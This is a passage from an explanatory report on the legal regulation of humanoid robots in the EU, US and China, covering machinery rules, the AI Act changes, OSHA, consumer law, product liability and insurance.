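- the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
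- it calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose a factory retrains its humanoid to carry three-metre pipes, a use the manufacturer didn't plan for. The pipes can hit people outside the area the robot's sensors cover, so the factory needs to connect another scanner to the safety controller. The factory then has to assess the modified robot and declare its conformity. Retraining the robot to sort a new kind of bolt would probably not trigger these duties. A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use is exempt from them.

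A planned change, such as a monthly software update, can't be a substantial modification, but the maker has to cover it in the original risk assessment. Announcing an update in advance is much easier than predicting how retraining will change a neural network.

The definition also covers changes to learned software less well than changes to hardware. If an outside firm retrains a humanoid's person detector and the detector starts to miss crouching workers, the risk has clearly increased, but the remedy may be a better detector rather than a new guard or a more stable base. The firm could then argue that its change wasn't substantial, even though it affected the robot's most important safety function.

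### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

EU lawmakers originally meant AI safety components in machinery to also meet the AI Act, whose detailed requirements for high-risk systems include rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules on 27 July 2026.

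Under the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can follow AI Act standards and benefit from the presumption of conformity. But those standards are also late, and lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act.

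Machinery was moved mainly to avoid regulating the same component twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Before the move, its maker might have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents the confederation's case with an imagined forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the change leaves AI safeguards unsettled until 2028, that standards can't replace legal duties,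 and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

Before the change, the notified bodies had agreed in their own guidance that a machinery assessor could also check the AI Act requirements without becoming a full AI Act assessor. One body could therefore have done both jobs, although the maker would still have had two sets of requirements to follow.

The argument that there is a gap is weaker. The AI Act's rules for machinery weren't due to apply until August 2027, and Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to August 2028 for the products that remain under the Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, the equivalent rules for machinery will apply no later than the rules for those products. Workers have lost certainty more than time, because a promise of equivalent rules has replaced a finished set.

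The Machinery Regulation also covers AI more fully than Ståhl and Romani suggest. It already requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions, and makers must ensure that the data are kept for a year. Those data would help explain the forklift's failure. But they are kept only to show an authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the regulation, so this rule would give the driver and the safety representative no right to them.

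The undefined term "self-evolving" also affects which machine safety components are high-risk under the AI Act, because they count as high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment. If a frozen person detector isn't self-evolving, it may not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the new requirements of 2028.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. It has authority over the employer that uses a humanoid, but not over the company that designed it.

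To penalise an employer under the general duty, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. Inspectors often use published standards as evidence of both. Without a standard for balancing robots, they would have to rely on other evidence, such as a manual warning that the robot will fall when someone presses the emergency stop.

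Private laboratories do much of the product testing. OSHA recognises some of them to certify workplace equipment, mainly electrical, and one of these approved an earlier version of Agility's Digit. These laboratories test products against existing standards, so their mark may be good evidence that a robot won't cause an electric shock or a fire, but little evidence of how often it falls.

Home robots come under consumer law. They need no general approval before sale, and no mandatory federal safety standard covers humanoids. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the federal consumer safety agency, normally within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. The agency must also rely on a voluntary standard where one would adequately reduce the risk and most makers would follow it.

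American makers want to keep the emphasis on voluntary standards, as Agility's chief executive has urged, and their argument about speed is reasonable. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, over twice as long as ISO allows for a typical project. Engineers can also revise a voluntary standard more easily when designs change. But someone has to insist that makers follow it. A large warehouse operator can refuse to buy a robot without a certificate, while a family buying a household robot has little influence and may not know which certificate to ask for.

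China relies more on binding standards. Under its Standardization Law, companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory national standard. The nine mandatory humanoid standards proposed in December 2026 would therefore bind makers directly, but China hasn't yet written them. Until it does, general product law applies there too.

### One humanoid in a factory and a home

Suppose a company sells a 60-kilogram walking humanoid in the spring of 2027. The robot uses a frozen neural network to detect people and receives monthly updates. One customer uses it to move parts in a factory, another to tidy a family home. According to Le Fil Robotique, the rules that apply depend on how a robot is actually used, not on what it looks like.

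| Use | Main rules | Evidence a maker can use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU factory | Machinery Regulation and employers' workplace duties | Fence or scanner with a known performance level, tests, safety case | A standard for falls and balanced stops |
| EU home | Machinery Regulation, or rules for household and radio equipment; general product safety law | The 2014 service robot standard, tests, safety case | A clear classification and an agreed test for noticing children |
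| US factory | The employer's general duty and OSHA's machine rules | Laboratory approval, site risk assessment | A robot-specific federal rule |
| US home | Defect reporting, recalls and state liability law | Voluntary certification, company tests | Any general approval before sale |

In the European factory, the simplest solution is a fenced cell, where people's safety doesn't depend on the person detector. Without the fence, the detector becomes a safety function, and the maker has to decide whether the detector is self-evolving. The employer also has to assess the risks of using the robot in that workplace.

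Home robots are harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that washes dishes and folds laundry might fit it too, but the regulation doesn't settle the question. If the humanoid counts as a household appliance, its maker still has to sell a safe product, but the regulation's requirements for autonomous mobile machines don't apply, and no notified body has to assess learned safety functions such as the person detector.

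That would be a strange result, because a factory has trained adults and a risk assessment, while a home may have a toddler on the floor. If the robot counts as machinery, the maker has to design for users without specialist knowledge and for animals as well as people. Machinery is the better classification for a heavy robot that walks and handles objects, whatever chores it does. Until the Commission or a court confirms this, a cautious maker should meet the machinery requirements.

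Neither customer has an accepted figure for how often the robot may fall. The factory can keep people out of the robot's range, but a family can't reasonably do that in its living room.

### Who carries the risk

In the EU, the maker carries most of the legal risk. The Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. It may avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

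In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays injured employees regardless of fault, and in return they generally can't sue their employer. They can still sue the robot's maker. The lack of a standard didn't protect the maker of the industrial robot that killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979. His family sued the company, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million, three years before the first American national standard for industrial robots.

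Humanoids have no comparable public record of claims. The best-known dispute is about a warning rather than an injury. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleged that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it fired him for poor performance. The lawsuit doesn't establish that the robots are unsafe, but it shows how much outsiders may depend on people inside a company to learn about a hazard.

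Insurers lack the years of claims for autonomous robots that they have for cars, so they can limit their share of the risk by charging more, capping their payments or refusing to cover robots that work outside barriers. Each of these choices returns part of the cost to the maker or the employer. Insurers could also partly make up for a missing standard by requiring a fence or an independent test as a condition of cover.

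The people near the robot bear the physical risk but have the least say in how much to accept. An injured employee can usually get workers' compensation. A visiting contractor or a neighbour's child may have to bring a claim against the owner or the maker, and can recover only what the defendant or its insurer can pay. The new directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance, so a start-up with one product and little cash could be fully liable for an accident and still leave the victim without compensation.
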